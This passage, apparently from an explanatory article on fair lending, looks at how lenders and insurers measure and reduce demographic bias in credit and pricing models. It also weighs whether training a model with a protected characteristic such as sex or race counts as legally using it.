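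One lender gives its model builders a tool that reports an estimate of bias without showing them anyone's race. The lender limits how often they can use it because, a lawyer there explained, someone who ran it 150 times could infer the demographic information. Other lenders let the same team build and test the model, but the team finishes the most accurate model before testing it for disparities.

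An outside organization could hold the data instead of the lender. Xin and colleagues point to British proposals for trusted intermediaries that would link a firm's decisions to people's recorded characteristics and return only the results. This would avoid the errors that come from inferring race, but applicants would still have to trust the intermediary.

### Is training with the characteristic a use of it?

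If the lender retrains its model to reduce the gap between women and men, the new model may refuse a man whom the old one would have approved. He could argue that he lost his loan because the lender changed its model with sex in mind. The lender could answer that the new model never received his sex and would have refused a woman with the same file. Both statements can be true, so the dispute is about whether the law should apply only to the decision or also to how the lender built the model.

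Most lenders take the cautious view. A bank lawyer told Black and colleagues that people in the industry don't think they can use demographics to build a model, even to reduce discrimination. Black and colleagues disagree with that reading of the law. Sharma, whose adjuster trains on the protected characteristic, accepts that the legality of doing so is unsettled. The CFPB's 2026 rule probably makes lenders more cautious, because it also covers criteria designed with the intention of "advantaging" a group.

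Some firms have settled on a compromise. One engineer's legal department approved a search that tried many combinations of inputs and settings and used demographic data only to measure each finished model. But the search used those measurements to choose what to try next, so the characteristic still influenced the final model. The compromise may be easier to defend in court, but for applicants it differs little from training on the characteristic directly.

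The purpose of the training may matter more than the stage at which the characteristic enters. A lender that retrains its model until approval rates are nearly equal is aiming for a group result, so the refused man has a stronger argument. An insurer that averages the group out of its prices is using the group to remove its effect on the postcode. If the law also forbids this averaging, people in the second postcode will keep paying $60 more because of the group, although the insurer can truthfully say it never used the group.
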